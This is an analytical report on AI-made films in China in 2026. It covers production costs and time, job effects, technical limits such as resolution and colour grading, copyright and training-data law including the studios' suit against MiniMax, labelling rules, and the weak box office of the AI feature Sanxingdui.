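Wang estimated that filming the six-hour story with actors would have cost at least 100,000 yuan, counting equipment, transport, lighting, the cast and a martial-arts fight. That is nearly a hundred times what he said the AI version cost. As a director, he knows what shoots cost, but he gave the estimate on the spot. With a small budget and a real camera, he would probably have left out the fight and not followed the hero from childhood to old age. He also conceded that AI could not yet fully match the look of filmed footage, so the 100,000-yuan version would have looked better.

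The saving on music is easier to believe. Xu and Deng put a composer's fee at several thousand to tens of thousands of yuan, plus time for discussion and changes. N.I. had a usable track within minutes, though Lightcone still paid a composer.

A larger production may have to pay for both AI and traditional methods, and AI adds to its budget for as long as it keeps both. Li told Xu and Deng that some animated features were trying an all-AI process while keeping their traditional departments as insurance.

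### A month instead of six

Xu and Deng write that a film like *愿力司* would take at least half a year to make with traditional 3D animation, compared with one month with AI. They don't say how many animators the traditional method would need, so the comparison doesn't show how much labour AI saved.

The writing took N.I. one or two weeks, and AI could do little to shorten the argument over Azhi's motives. Suppose the traditional film takes 26 weeks and the AI film takes four, with two weeks of each spent on the script. Production would be twelve times faster, falling from 24 weeks to two, but the whole film would be only six and a half times faster. Even if a model produced every shot instantly, the writing would still take two weeks.

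Some of the time saved is spent checking details. The Paper describes Tri-Head's film as a realistic short about Red Army soldiers, with a battle at a river crossing. AI sped up Yu Xi's research, but he then had to check whether the plants suited Guizhou in January 1935, how high the bank would stand after the water rose, and whether the stones on the shore were a local kind. He asked friends from Guizhou about the details. A crew filming at that river would not have needed to check the stones, but it would have had to travel there.

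The creators also disagreed about when to stop. Some told the observers they would keep generating as long as there was time, because the next version might be a pleasant surprise. Others thought it best to stop at the first version that met their expectations. The same film could therefore take a week or a month with the same software.

Results from larger productions are equally mixed. Gong reports that Netflix used generative AI for a collapsing building in the series *El Eternauta* and finished the scene ten times faster than it would have with traditional effects, but that Bona spent two years on *Sanxingdui: Future Past*. A collapsing building suits AI because it is on screen for only a few seconds and viewers don't need to recognise it later.

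### Jobs and newcomers

Huang Lei of Lightcone told Yicai that work that once needed a team of 25 might now need only four people. He was giving his impression of the industry, not the staffing of his own film. Lightcone has two members, but it also used other actors and a composer, and people mixed the sound by hand. His estimate seems reasonable for an animated short or a sample reel, but much less so for a realistic drama like the one he had just made.

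The evidence of lost work is clearest for extras. In *AI Is Reshaping Film Production, Replacing Extras and Slashing Costs*, Liu (2026) interviewed the director Yi Xiaoxing, who said that a film might once have needed from 1,000 to more than 10,000 background performers and that AI had already changed this. Yi expected AI to cut production costs by more than half. Extras are obvious candidates for replacement because they stand far from the camera and their faces seldom have to match from one scene to the next. Digital crowds had replaced many of them long before generative AI, so not all of the decline is new.

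New jobs are appearing as well. Yicai's *当AI全面嵌入电影制作，下一个独立片种会是AI电影吗* (2026) ("As AI enters every part of filmmaking, will AI film be the next separate category?") quotes Zheng Wei of ASUS, who had come across prompt engineers and assistants to AI directors. Neither Yi nor Zheng gave employment figures, so their remarks don't show whether the new jobs will make up for those that disappear.

Huang Jianxin's full story about AI companies that did not dare to hire film graduates is also less gloomy than Guancha's headline. The Xiamen companies told him that graduates had criticised every step of their work, and that with such people on staff there would have been no micro-dramas. But the companies had begun hiring graduates the year before, once they were producing enough to start worrying about quality.

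Huang Lei cared more about who gets to make a first film. Under the old system, he told Yicai, a talented person had to make an independent short, then a feature, and then win a prize or the respect of colleagues before anyone would invest. This could take 20 years or a lifetime. Now, he said, a beginner can show an investor an AI sample and ask for five million yuan to make the real film. Huang Jianxin argued more broadly at the forum that anyone could take part in poetry or dance, but cinema shut out 99% of people because it required money.

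The four teams' experience offers some support for this. Li Xinxin would once have started at the bottom of a film company, but she already had a studio and hoped to make an animated feature. Jiefang Daily reports that all four teams were discussing possible commercial projects by 16 June, but it doesn't report whether any had signed a contract. But the teams had also just spent a month with famous directors, which most beginners can't do.

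An AI sample may do less to help a beginner stand out as more people make one. Zhang Chiyu, one of the supervisors, said the last few pitching events he had attended all included AI videos. If every script came with a convincing sample, the samples would still help investors understand the projects, but investors would have the same amount of money and would have to choose on other grounds.

Paying for credits is also a barrier, though a lower one than hiring a film crew. At the forum, MiniMax's vice-president Yan Yijun regretted that Chinese universities spent heavily on AI education while students had to pay for the tools themselves. MiniMax would benefit if universities bought subscriptions, but his complaint was fair, since a student working as N.I. did would have needed roughly 10,000 to 20,000 yuan for one short.

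At the Shanghai TV Festival the same month, the producer Bai Yicong said he expected people like himself to lose their jobs to a younger generation used to working with AI, rather than to the software. He said he had done well out of the previous era and seemed fairly relaxed about the prospect, but an extra or a junior animator has less to fall back on.

### From a phone to a cinema screen

Realistic people were a bigger problem than the blurred "cream shots" in N.I.'s indoor scenes. The Paper lists "plastic" faces without wrinkles or reddened eyes, feet that slide over the ground and bodies that seem to float. Teams often switched models because one might be good at faces and another at movement, but switching made the acting less consistent.

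Bicycle Kids avoided most of these problems because *活下来的碎片* has no continuing characters. According to The Paper, the observers thought this kind of video essay was the form best suited to AI at the time.

#### Resolution

Li told Xu and Deng that many video tools could deliver only 1080p video in MP4 files. For the premiere, N.I. used other software to enlarge its picture to 4K. A 1080p frame has about 2.1 million pixels (1,920 × 1,080) and a 4K frame has about 8.3 million (3,840 × 2,160), so the software had to generate three of every four pixels. It can sharpen edges convincingly, but it can't recover detail missing from the original clip.

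Quji Xiaojiang, who runs AI production at Bona, told the forum that a cinema screen is more than 8,000 times the size of a phone. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because people sit much further from a cinema screen. A phone 15 centimetres wide, held 30 centimetres away, fills about 28 degrees of the viewer's field of view, so a 1080p picture has about 68 pixels per degree. A screen 14 metres wide, seen from 14 metres, fills about 53 degrees, so the same picture has only 36 pixels per degree. People with good eyesight can distinguish about 60. A clip that looks sharp on a phone can therefore look soft from the middle of a cinema, while true 4K, at 72 pixels per degree, would not.

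Resolution alone doesn't keep AI footage out of cinemas, since many ordinary films have been shown there in 2K, which is only slightly wider than 1080p. But a cream shot lacks the real detail that a good camera records at that resolution.

MiniMax shared this limitation with Google, which offers 720p clips from its Veo 3.1 Lite model and sells enlargement to 4K as an extra. Higher resolution also costs more to generate. MiniMax charges developers 0.7 points for a six-second clip from one Hailuo model at 768p and 1.3 points at 1080p, nearly twice as much for about twice the pixels. If the price kept rising in proportion to the number of pixels, each attempt to generate a clip directly in 4K, including failed ones, would cost four times as much as in 1080p.

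#### Colour and layers

Zhang told Xu and Deng that AI footage was hard to use in colour grading, when specialists adjust a film's colours, because it came without layered files. In conventional effects work, artists can deliver the actor, the background and the smoke separately, so a colourist can make a wall less green without changing the actor. A generated clip is a single layer, so somebody has to outline the wall in every frame, or 120 frames for five seconds of film. Generating the clip again to fix the wall may also change the actor's face.

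The file format adds to the difficulty. MP4 files usually store 256 levels of brightness for each colour, while professional cameras often record 1,024 or more. The difference becomes visible when a colourist brightens a dark scene and a smooth shadow breaks up into bands.

Engineers could solve much of this, but Zhang doubted that AI companies would try. He put the Chinese film market at 20 billion yuan and said it was too small to be their priority. Huang Lei likewise thought that the platforms sold computing power to the general public rather than to a few demanding professionals. Twenty billion yuan is more than a hundred times what Hailuo earned in the first nine months of 2025, but most of the money people spend on cinema tickets never reaches a software company.

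The films also didn't show the best that AI could do in June 2026. Yan told the forum that creators had used MiniMax's model more a few months earlier, but that Seedance was now ahead and everyone had moved to it. As an executive, Yan had no reason to invent a competitor's lead. Yan also said that new models arrive about every two months, so the faults seen in June may be gone from the tools on sale in December. Blurred rooms will probably be fixed before missing layers, because ordinary users complain about blur and have no use for layers.

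### The price of control

Zhang's main argument about cost was that AI saves money for a director who accepts most of what the model produces. One who wants to control every detail will spend about as much as with traditional methods, at least for now.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a shot has to meet k separate requirements, such as the right expression, the right lamp and the right moment to turn around, and that the model meets each of them with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of generations needed for one good clip is then

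N = 1 / pᵏ

If p, the chance of meeting each requirement in one generation, is 0.8, a shot with three requirements takes about two generations, one with ten takes about nine and one with fifteen takes about 28. In traditional effects work, each extra requirement adds labour, but the artist can correct the lamp without losing the expression. The traditional cost therefore rises more or less steadily, while the cost of repeated generation multiplies and eventually exceeds it.

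This formula overstates the difficulty, because a creator can keep a good clip and repair one part of it, or hide a fault in the edit. Creators can also raise p. Wang's line drawings fixed the positions of his characters, and Lightcone's redrawing fixed the acting. TMTPost reports that Wu Hankun filmed himself on a phone, without make-up or a set, and gave the footage to the model. He had noticed that his eyes open to different sizes when he is surprised, while AI makes them the same. This was probably the best value in the whole project, since a phone video costs almost nothing, but it only worked because Wu can act.

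Zhang used AI mostly at the start of a film, when a director has only a vague idea and wants to see many possibilities. Almost any picture can be useful then, so k is small. In the final effects, the director knows exactly what is missing, so fewer pictures are useful and k is larger. This difference fits the four films better than a general claim that AI is cheap or expensive, and it explains how Wu Xiyuan could make seven minutes for 2,000 yuan while N.I. spent ten times that.

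### Whether AI films belong in cinemas

Yu Baimei advised film companies to wait two years, but was certain that AI would eventually become part of cinema. He told Yicai that audiences would accuse the industry of caring only about costs, not about making better films. In Ge's *AI Can Cut Costs and Open Doors for Young Creators*, he said there was no point in using AI to make "affordable alternatives" to ordinary films. He hoped for pictures that a camera could not produce, and thought some inexperienced young creators were already finding them.

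His warning is therefore mainly about AI footage that tries to pass for live action. The producer Ren Ning largely agreed, although he expected films with a lot of AI in cinemas within a year or two. Ren told Yicai that AI was already common in effects, such as scenes with huge armies, and fairly mature in animation, but that live-action films would need longer. The two disagree mostly about timing, and a company planning an animated film could follow the advice of both.

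Quji's doubts carry particular weight because she had tried to make an AI feature herself. She said that her team had struggled with the models every day on *Sanxingdui* because none was built for film, and that a good short video on a phone doesn't prove anyone can sit through two hours of AI storytelling. Gong calls *Sanxingdui* China's first AI-assisted feature to reach cinemas, but Guancha reports that in mid-June it had only a release permit and a plan to open nationwide later in the year.

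Picture quality is a bigger obstacle to a two-hour AI film than cost. At 48 yuan a second, the credits would cost about 340,000 yuan, which is very little for a feature. But the same faces and rooms would have to return in hundreds of shots, and over two hours viewers could tire of small faults that they forgive in seven minutes. *Hell Grind* shows that a small team can generate 95 minutes of film in two weeks, but the production figures don't show whether people want to watch it.

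China Daily's *AI and the future of movies* (2026) also quotes Quji as saying that the technology could not yet meet the public's expectations of high-quality films. Guancha attributes almost the same remark to Li Zao of the Shanghai Film Company, who added that the label "made with AI" may lower audiences' expectations. Whichever executive said it acknowledged this limit despite having good reason to want cheaper films.

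Wang Changtian, chairman of the film company Enlight Media, accepted that AI could do more of the work on basic entertainment. He told China Daily that technology is only one of many factors in a masterpiece that combines many arts. Few people on the other side would deny this. Zhang thought that asking whether a film used AI well was like asking which camera had shot it, because people come for the story. Wang's distinction is still useful for the business, since most films are not masterpieces and many people work on basic entertainment.

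The actor Tony Leung, who chaired the festival's main jury, objected to AI on principle, saying that it works within limits set by people and from existing material, and so "has no soul". Yicai reports that he would not license AI to generate performances of him. His objection is strong against a film that nobody has really directed, but weaker against *愿力司*, whose makers argued for days about a mother's grief, or *我能*, in which a real actor gave the performance. Audiences have also cried over drawn characters for about ninety years. Leung could answer that animators create the feeling by hand, frame by frame, and that a prompt is a poor substitute. Li's complaint that she could not precisely control the acting gives this argument some support.

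At the forum, Huang Jianxin described AI cinema as a fourth kind of film, alongside live action, animation and documentary. Treating it as a separate genre would avoid comparisons with live action. But a genre based on a tool is hard to define when films combine that tool with other methods. Lightcone filmed actors and then redrew them, and the festival's closing film, *群星闪耀时*, which Huang himself produced, combined live actors with effects and some AI in post-production. If Li Zao is right about the label, many producers would also prefer not to have it.

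The younger creators had a more practical reason for optimism. Wang Ze told Yicai that *愿力司* looked no different from finished computer animation and asked people to be patient with a technology only a few years old. His first claim is generous, given the cream shots. But without AI he would have had no animated film at all, so he had less to lose by accepting a flawed picture than an established director who can get a crew.

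At a film festival forum in Xiamen in November, the director Zhang Yimou said that AI had had little effect on concerts and plays but was changing the rules for film, according to China.org.cn's *Zhang Yimou addresses AI concerns as film festival reps discuss industry challenges* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *At Film Festival, Director Zhang Yimou Says AI Will Threaten Cinema* (2026) reports that he wondered why people would go to a cinema when those in stations and airports already watch AI videos and micro-dramas for free, and sometimes even receive small payments for watching. Better pictures would not solve that problem. Even so, he thought subtle acting was beyond AI, and he urged young filmmakers to use the technology.

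If he is right, cinemas could lose part of their audience to AI without showing an AI film, and waiting two years would not protect them. Huang Jianxin had told the June forum there would be fewer cinemas if audiences chose other ways of watching. His film school in Xiamen wants its students to be able to make web series and vertical videos as well as films.

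## Copyright, training data and consent

The law firm JunHe ran a workshop at AI Backlot called "A legal guide to avoiding trouble in AI filmmaking". Shanghai Observer summarises it as three rules, based on Chinese and American cases: keep records of what people created, make sure the AI tool is lawful, and settle the contracts first. The newspaper doesn't name the cases or explain the rules, but the reasons for the rules are fairly clear from the law.

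Records of how a film was made matter because copyright protects human creation, and a finished clip doesn't show how much work a person put into it. The choice of tool matters because a film can infringe copyright even if its makers never saw the training data. A distributor will also want a guarantee that nobody else has a claim on the film.

Contracts matter because the default rules are a poor fit for small AI teams. China's Copyright Law gives the copyright in a film to its producer, while the writer, director, cinematographer and composer keep their credits and any agreed payment. When two people make a film from their own homes, it may be unclear who the producer is. In the United States, two people who set out to make a single work together normally own it jointly. Either can license it non-exclusively without asking the other, as long as they share the profits. A pair like Hou Zuxin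 and Mark Wachholz, working between Beijing and Berlin, would also have to decide which country's law governs their agreement.

An AI company's terms may state that users own what they generate. Those terms settle ownership between the user and the company, but they can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognise.

### Who can own an AI-assisted film

US copyright law requires an author to be human. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author of a picture, so the judges did not have to decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author.

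The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users of current systems enough control to claim copyright in the output, because the software determines how the words become a picture. People can still claim copyright in material they made themselves that remains visible in the result, their creative changes to it, and an original selection or arrangement of generated parts. The Office had already applied this distinction in 2023 to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, protecting Kris Kashtanova's text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual pictures, which were made with the image generator Midjourney. Effort alone isn't enough for copyright either, and the Office refused to register a picture by Jason Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts.

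Chinese courts have been more willing to grant copyright protection to AI-generated work. In November 2023, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a portrait of a young woman that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court found that his prompts, settings and adjustments showed enough intellectual effort and personal expression, and ordered a blogger who had used the picture to pay him 500 yuan. China's Copyright Law doesn't mention AI, so the judges applied its general definition of a work as an original intellectual achievement.

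The same court later showed why JunHe's first rule is important. In a case over an AI picture of a pendant, which it publicised in 2025, the court ruled against a claimant who had no original records and offered a reconstruction of the process made afterwards. AI Backlot required the pairs to document their decisions and keep rejected material, which therefore gave them useful legal evidence as well as something for the observers to study.

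Some of the creators' descriptions would help them less in court. An American examiner could treat Wachholz's remark about AI being a creative partner as an admission that Wachholz did not author what the AI produced.

### What N.I. could protect

N.I.'s work on *愿力司* is documented well enough to apply these tests to it. The answers below are estimates, since no court in either country has ruled on the film.

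| Part of the film | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Script drafts | yes, for the words Wang and Li wrote | yes, on the same condition |
| The basic idea and the ink-wash style | no | no |
| Character and location pictures | probably not, if they came from prompts alone | probably, with good records |
| One clip chosen from 25 | probably not | possibly, if the pair directed the changes |
| Line art made from a screenshot | probably not | doubtful |
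| Selection, order and timing of shots | yes | yes |
| Music generated from an audio sample | probably not | doubtful |

The script has the strongest copyright protection of any part of the film. Wang wrote the first draft and Li revised it, so both have a claim to the final text. Anyone may make another film about a heavenly office that handles prayers, but not one that copies their scenes and dialogue.

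The Copyright Office says that choosing one result from a set does not make someone its author, so generating 25 versions of a shot and picking one would not be enough by that standard. The Beijing court's reasoning would help N.I. more if the files showed what Wang and Li disliked in each version and how they changed the instructions. If they only reran the same instructions, the 25 attempts would do little to support a claim of authorship.

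Wang's line art is a borderline case for copyright. An artist who draws a picture and has AI colour it can own the copyright in the drawn elements that survive. Wang's outlines show the composition he chose to keep, but software traced them from a generated clip.

The Jade Maiden's appearance may be the most valuable part for sequels or merchandise, but it has weak protection in the United States. Li recommended a concept artist's drawings for artistic reasons, and they would also give a film's owners a much better claim to its characters.

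### Training data in Chinese courts

Owning a film is a separate matter from whether the AI company could lawfully train its model on other people's films. Cai Jing and Qiu Jiexin (2026), lawyers at Jincheng Tongda, reviewed Chinese law on training in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* ("A Chinese-law compliance checklist for companies that train AI models"). Article 24 of the Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission, and training is not among them. Even a listed use must not interfere with normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm its owner. On this reading, unlicensed training has no exemption, but the courts in the three main cases avoided that conclusion in different ways.

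In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a website liable for producing pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, at users' request, even though the site used another company's model. The court awarded 10,000 yuan and ordered the site to block such pictures, but did not assess the model's training.

In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court considered whether AI training could be fair use. Users of a platform had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an existing model a particular character or style. The court held the platform partly responsible for the infringing results and awarded 30,000 yuan. But it said that training could be fair use if nobody showed that it was meant to reproduce the original expression or had harmed the owner's legitimate interests. The appeal court upheld the judgment without reviewing the fair use question.

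The most recent ruling came from the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court on 29 April 2026, two weeks before the AI Backlot pairs started work. A user had trained two LoRAs on more than 20 pictures of Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *斗破苍穹*, and sold them. The court held that training infringed the right of reproduction only when the model generated something substantially similar to the original. It cleared the platform, which reviewed models before publication, let people report infringement and acted on complaints.

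This helps AI companies in MiniMax's home city, but only to a limited extent. Cai and Qiu note that users supplied the training pictures in all three cases. None of the courts had to decide whether a company may collect a huge number of films to train its main model.

American courts usually ask whether the copying was fair use. Their answers were mixed by July, according to a summary by the law professor Contreras (2026). One judge accepted the training of a language model as fair use, but not a library of pirated books. Another thought such training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had argued their case poorly. Contreras also lists *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, in which a federal court in Delaware rejected fair use for a legal search tool. None of these rulings settles the law for video models.

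### The studios' suit against MiniMax

JunHe's advice to use lawful tools was awkward because the event's main tool came from a company accused of large-scale infringement. On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax and Nanonoble, the Singapore company that provides Hailuo AI, in a federal court in California. The studios sought up to $150,000 per work, according to PetaPixel's *Disney and Universal Launch Copyright Lawsuit Against Popular Chinese AI Video Generator* (2025).

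The studios allege that the companies used their films for training and that Hailuo produces their characters on request. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that MiniMax advertised Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", used the characters in the advertising, and continued after the studios sent a letter demanding that it stop. The generated pictures often contained costumes and background details that the prompt had not mentioned, which is useful evidence for the studios because it suggests that the details came from the model and not from the user.

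MiniMax denied infringement in its listing document of December 2025. At the time, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. was threatening to dismiss the suit because the studios had not served the defendants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. The studios said service could take eight to 24 months in China and Singapore.

In April 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. MiniMax argued that an American court had no authority over a Chinese company. Nanonoble said that registering a film does not automatically protect every character in it. MLex's *MiniMax, Nanonoble push for dismissal of studios' US copyright case* (2026) summarizes their replies in May, in which they added that the studios had not identified any scraping or copying in the United States, and that users choose what each output contains. Nanonoble also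 relied on *Cox*, a Supreme Court decision from March that limits a company's liability for what its customers do.

Blumenfeld rejected the request on 22 May, nine days after the pairs began making their films. He found that an application to register "MINIMAX" as a US trademark was a sufficient connection to the United States. He also accepted that famous characters can be protected in their own right, and that sample pictures made by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed infringement. The advertising defeated the argument from *Cox*, since a company that promotes an infringing use does more than provide a service.

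At this stage, a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether MiniMax infringed any copyright or whether fair use applies. The claim about outputs looks stronger than the one about training, because a jury can compare a generated Darth Vader with the original without knowing how the model works.

#### The counterclaim

In June Nanonoble made the unusual argument that the studios must cover its losses from the suit, which could include any damages awarded to them. The argument rests on Hailuo's terms, which the studios' investigators accepted when they signed up to produce their examples. The terms forbid infringing prompts and outputs, and require users to "defend, indemnify, and hold harmless" the company against claims arising from their use. The studios deny that the terms are enforceable here.

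*Disney seeks to invalidate Hailuo AI’s Terms of Use in Disney’s Answer* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, treats the counterclaim as serious because the studios raised so many defences to it. However, it would be strange if a company could protect itself from a lawsuit by forbidding people to collect the evidence.

This dispute matters to filmmakers too, because the same clause applies to ordinary users. If a Hailuo clip happens to resemble a studio's character, its maker could face a claim from the studio and a bill from Nanonoble. The AI Backlot pairs may have had different terms because they worked under an arrangement with the sponsor, but a subscriber probably would not.

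The case was still pending in the summer of 2026. Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker* reported no major developments more than a month after the studios answered the counterclaims. A map of American AI cases by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, dated 31 August, still listed the suit. By then the court had not ruled on the counterclaims or on MiniMax's liability.

The festival coverage paid little attention to this. Shanghai Observer reports that JunHe discussed American cases, and Xu and Deng raise the problem of copyright in training data, but neither account mentions the suit against the event's partner. JunHe may have mentioned it at the event. The suit was probably the most relevant American case for readers deciding whether to use the tool.

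### Labels and likenesses

Li told Xu and Deng that platforms now put so many "may be AI-generated" notices on videos because the technology has become good enough to pass for real. Chinese national rules that took effect on 1 September 2025 also require two kinds of label: a notice people can see or hear, and hidden information in the file that identifies the material as AI-generated and names the service. A video normally needs a visible notice at the start. People who upload AI material must declare it, and platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers.

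The rules mainly concern online services, so they matter more when a film is released on the internet than when it premieres in a hotel. Ordinary editing can remove the hidden information that the generator writes into a file. N.I. enlarged its film with other software, and the newly exported file may not have kept that information. If it is lost, the makers have to declare the AI material themselves.

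A label also gives viewers little information. *我能* uses redrawn performances by real actors, but it could carry the same label as a film with no actors. The label wouldn't show whether those actors consented.

Separately from copyright law, China's Civil Code generally requires permission to use a recognisable person's likeness, forbids faking it with digital technology, and gives voices similar protection. In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after companies turned her recordings into an AI voice. One of the companies owned the copyright in the recordings, but the court held that the copyright did not include permission to imitate her voice with AI.

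A standard acting contract may be too narrow for a team like Lightcone. The contract should specify whether the team may redraw the performance, generate new lines in the actor's voice or use the footage to train AI models. Wu Hankun could easily agree to the use of his own face, but the other actors needed to know how the team would use theirs.

In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules that would require labels on "digital humans" and forbid making one from somebody's personal information without consent. The rules were for online services with virtual people, so they would cover an AI presenter more clearly than a character in a short film.

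### Qiu Sheng's open model

At a festival event for makers of interactive work, the director Qiu Sheng said that many models were still black boxes and that the industry had not seriously dealt with the copyright in their data. According to Xu and Deng, Qiu wanted an open-source model trained on works that people chose to contribute. Each contributor would receive a share of the income based on how often the model drew on their work.

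As a formula, contributor i would receive

Pᵢ = M · wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where M is the money available and w measures how much the model used each work. The division is easy, but measuring w is not. A video model doesn't look up a film and cite it. Training changes millions or billions of numbers a little at a time, and every work influences many of the same numbers. In principle, engineers could train the model again without one film and see how the results changed. With 100,000 films, that would mean 100,000 more training runs. Cheaper methods estimate the influence, but they can disagree, and people would be arguing over money.

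The payments could also be very small. Hailuo earned US$17.5 million in the first nine months of 2025. If a tenth of that went to the owners of a million works, the average would be $1.75 per work. Contributors might upload hundreds of similar clips to increase their share.

If the model is open, anyone can download it and run it on their own computer, so nobody can count what they generate or collect a fee. The organisers could charge companies for a licence, or keep a paid online version, but they would lose some of the openness Qiu wanted. They would also have to check that contributors owned the material they gave. A director may not own the film, and the actors may never have agreed to let their performances be used for training.

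A simpler version is more realistic. The developer could pay a fixed fee to train the model on licensed works, and users could then choose references from a catalogue. The software can count those choices exactly, so each time a filmmaker selected Qiu's lighting as a reference, Qiu would receive a payment. Adobe already does something similar to the first part. Since 2023 it has paid bonuses to stock library contributors whose pictures helped train its image generator, Firefly. Such a system wouldn't measure a work's general influence on the model, but contributors would at least know what they had agreed to and how the payment worked.

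## What followed, July to December 2026

### The teams and a second edition

In June, five finalist teams were talking about starting businesses in Shanghai, and all four production teams were discussing commercial projects. It is unclear how those talks ended. By early December, there was no easily found public record of a company, signed contract, later screening or further prize for any of the four production teams. Some may exist, since a two-person studio or small commission rarely makes the news. MiniMax's page about the event shows work by Bicycle Kids, N.I. and Tri-Head, but none credited to Lightcone.

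Plans for a second AI Backlot are also unclear. Tong Ying told Jiefang Daily that SIFF would keep bringing AI into production and make it part of the festival's market and its training schemes for young filmmakers, but she didn't promise to repeat the unit. No announcement for 2027 had been found by December, but SIFF opened the first call only in March, so this is weak evidence against a second edition.

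### An AI feature in cinemas

The most public test of AI filmmaking after the festival was Bona's *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, a 100-minute science fiction film that opened on 23 October. Bona's head of AI production, Quji Xiaojiang, had complained about the available models in June. In the film, an archaeologist discovers that the patterns on ancient bronzes from Sanxingdui, a site in Sichuan, contain a binary code that could end a crisis caused by a super-AI. AI generated all the images, and the characters are invented digital figures, not copies of actors.

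Bona had first wanted to make a live-action film. Shi (2026) reports in *首部拿“龙标”的AI电影票房破50万，100分钟留得住观众吗？* ("Can the first AI film with a release permit hold an audience for 100 minutes?") that the scenes would have been too expensive to build and shoot, so the company made a short AI series and then the feature. Nearly 100 people worked on it. Chen (2026) reports in *China's first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* that it cost over 10 million yuan (US$1.5 million) and that the team generated more than 1.2 million preliminary images, or about 200 for each second of film. Chen also mentions more than 100 "full-film iterations", but Shi's account of over 100 small revisions and five larger ones is easier to believe.

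*Sanxingdui* cost roughly 1,700 yuan a second, nearly three times as much as *Hell Grind*, the American AI feature. It also took two years of work, so it is a poor example of AI replacing a film crew with a couple of people at home.

#### The box office

The film did very badly at the box office. By the first Sunday it had taken 1.152 million yuan, and that day's showings averaged 1.1 viewers each, according to Cailian Press's *首部AI院线电影遇冷，上映3天收获115万票房* (2026) ("First AI film in cinemas gets a cold reception"). The total after nine days was 1.531 million yuan, as Diyi Xianchang's *首部AI院线电影上映9天票房仅153万* (2026) reported on 31 October. At the ticket prices of 19.9 to 39.9 yuan reported in the Chinese press, that is between 38,000 and 77,000 tickets. Chinese cinemas usually keep more than half of ticket revenue. If the makers received 40%, they had recovered about 600,000 yuan, or 6% of a 10-million-yuan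 budget.

A lack of screens doesn't explain this. Shi reports that on the second day *Sanxingdui* had about 3% of all showings in China but only 1% of the takings, so each showing earned about a third of the average.

Bona promoted *Sanxingdui* as the first Chinese film made with AI to receive a permit for cinemas. That is doubtful, because films need a permit for commercial release in China, and *团圆令* (roughly "Reunion Order"), an AI-generated animation about two pandas sent to Taiwan, had already opened on 28 February. *Sanxingdui* was probably the first in a photorealistic style. Zhidx's *首部！国产AI超写实电影上院线了* (2026) ("A first: a Chinese photorealistic AI film is in cinemas") reports that *团圆令* took only 62,000 yuan on its first day but finished with 15 million, almost ten times what *Sanxingdui* had taken after nine days. Such a high total is unusual after so slow a start. Group bookings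 by schools or employers might explain it, in which case the total is weaker evidence of how many people chose to see an AI film.

For comparison, *牛来*, an animation made without AI that opened in August, took in 64 million yuan, according to Zhidx. It had the advantage of the summer season, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

#### What went wrong

Opinions of the pictures were much better than the takings suggest. Zhidx found mostly favourable comments on the ticketing app Maoyan after the first day, but people who rush to see an AI film are probably more interested in AI than most. Ziniu News's *5天票房130.4万，首部“龙标”AI院线长片票房遇冷* (2026) reports that viewers admired the bronze trees and ritual scenes but found the dialogue awkward and the faces stiff.

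*上映3日仅收获百万票房，首部AI院线电影为何遇冷？* ("Why did the first AI film in cinemas get a cold reception?"; Kong, 2026) lists the faults in more detail. Characters decide to go to a snowy mountain and are there in the next shot. They hike in shirts and leather shoes, and an avalanche leaves their clothes and hair unchanged. One character has a blank face in one shot and is sobbing in the next, but their eyes aren't red.

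Kong blames the short clips that video models produce. A journey is hard to generate because the people, clothes and light have to stay consistent across many clips, so it is easiest to leave it out. Kong also cites Google's work on long videos, published in September, which describes how small differences in costumes, props and light accumulate from shot to shot.

This is a good explanation for the faces and perhaps for the clothes. It is weaker for the missing journeys, since ordinary films also cut from a decision to an arrival, and most shots of people walking need only a few seconds. The film also sends a king of ancient Shu, in what is now Sichuan, to Egypt, where he meets a pharaoh who speaks fluent Chinese. Limits on clip length don't explain that plot. The observers in Shanghai had argued that writers remain responsible for an AI film, and *Sanxingdui* illustrates this better than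 any of the four shorts.

### The forecasts made in June

The producer Ren Ning had predicted that films making deep use of AI might reach cinemas within a year or two. *Sanxingdui* did so four months later. For animation, the prediction was already out of date, because *团圆令* had reached cinemas before Ren spoke.

Yu Baimei's advice to wait two years was about whether companies should present AI as cinema, rather than their ability to do so. *Sanxingdui* supports his advice so far. It was photorealistic, the kind of AI film that worried him most, and few people wanted to pay for it. But it is one film with a weak story, and his two years don't end until June 2028.

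The director Zhang Yimou's worry about free AI videos also looks reasonable. Kong reports that AI-generated short dramas had more than 200 billion views in September on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A view on a phone may last only seconds, so this figure is not comparable to cinema visits. More than 60% of the micro-dramas released in the second quarter of 2026 were AI-generated, according to industry figures quoted by Shi. On television, the AI series *后西游记* ("Later Journey to the West") started on Hunan TV in late August and had the highest rating among provincial satellite channels in its time slot, Ziniu News reports. Audiences in China were willing to watch AI drama when it cost them nothing extra.

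Investors were keener on *Sanxingdui* than audiences were. Bona's shares rose by the daily limit after it announced the release date, and did so twice more in October, before falling back. The company had lost 169 million yuan in the first half of the year, so an AI film could help it by showing investors a new business, even if the film lost money. This is one reason not to treat the number of AI features as a measure of demand.

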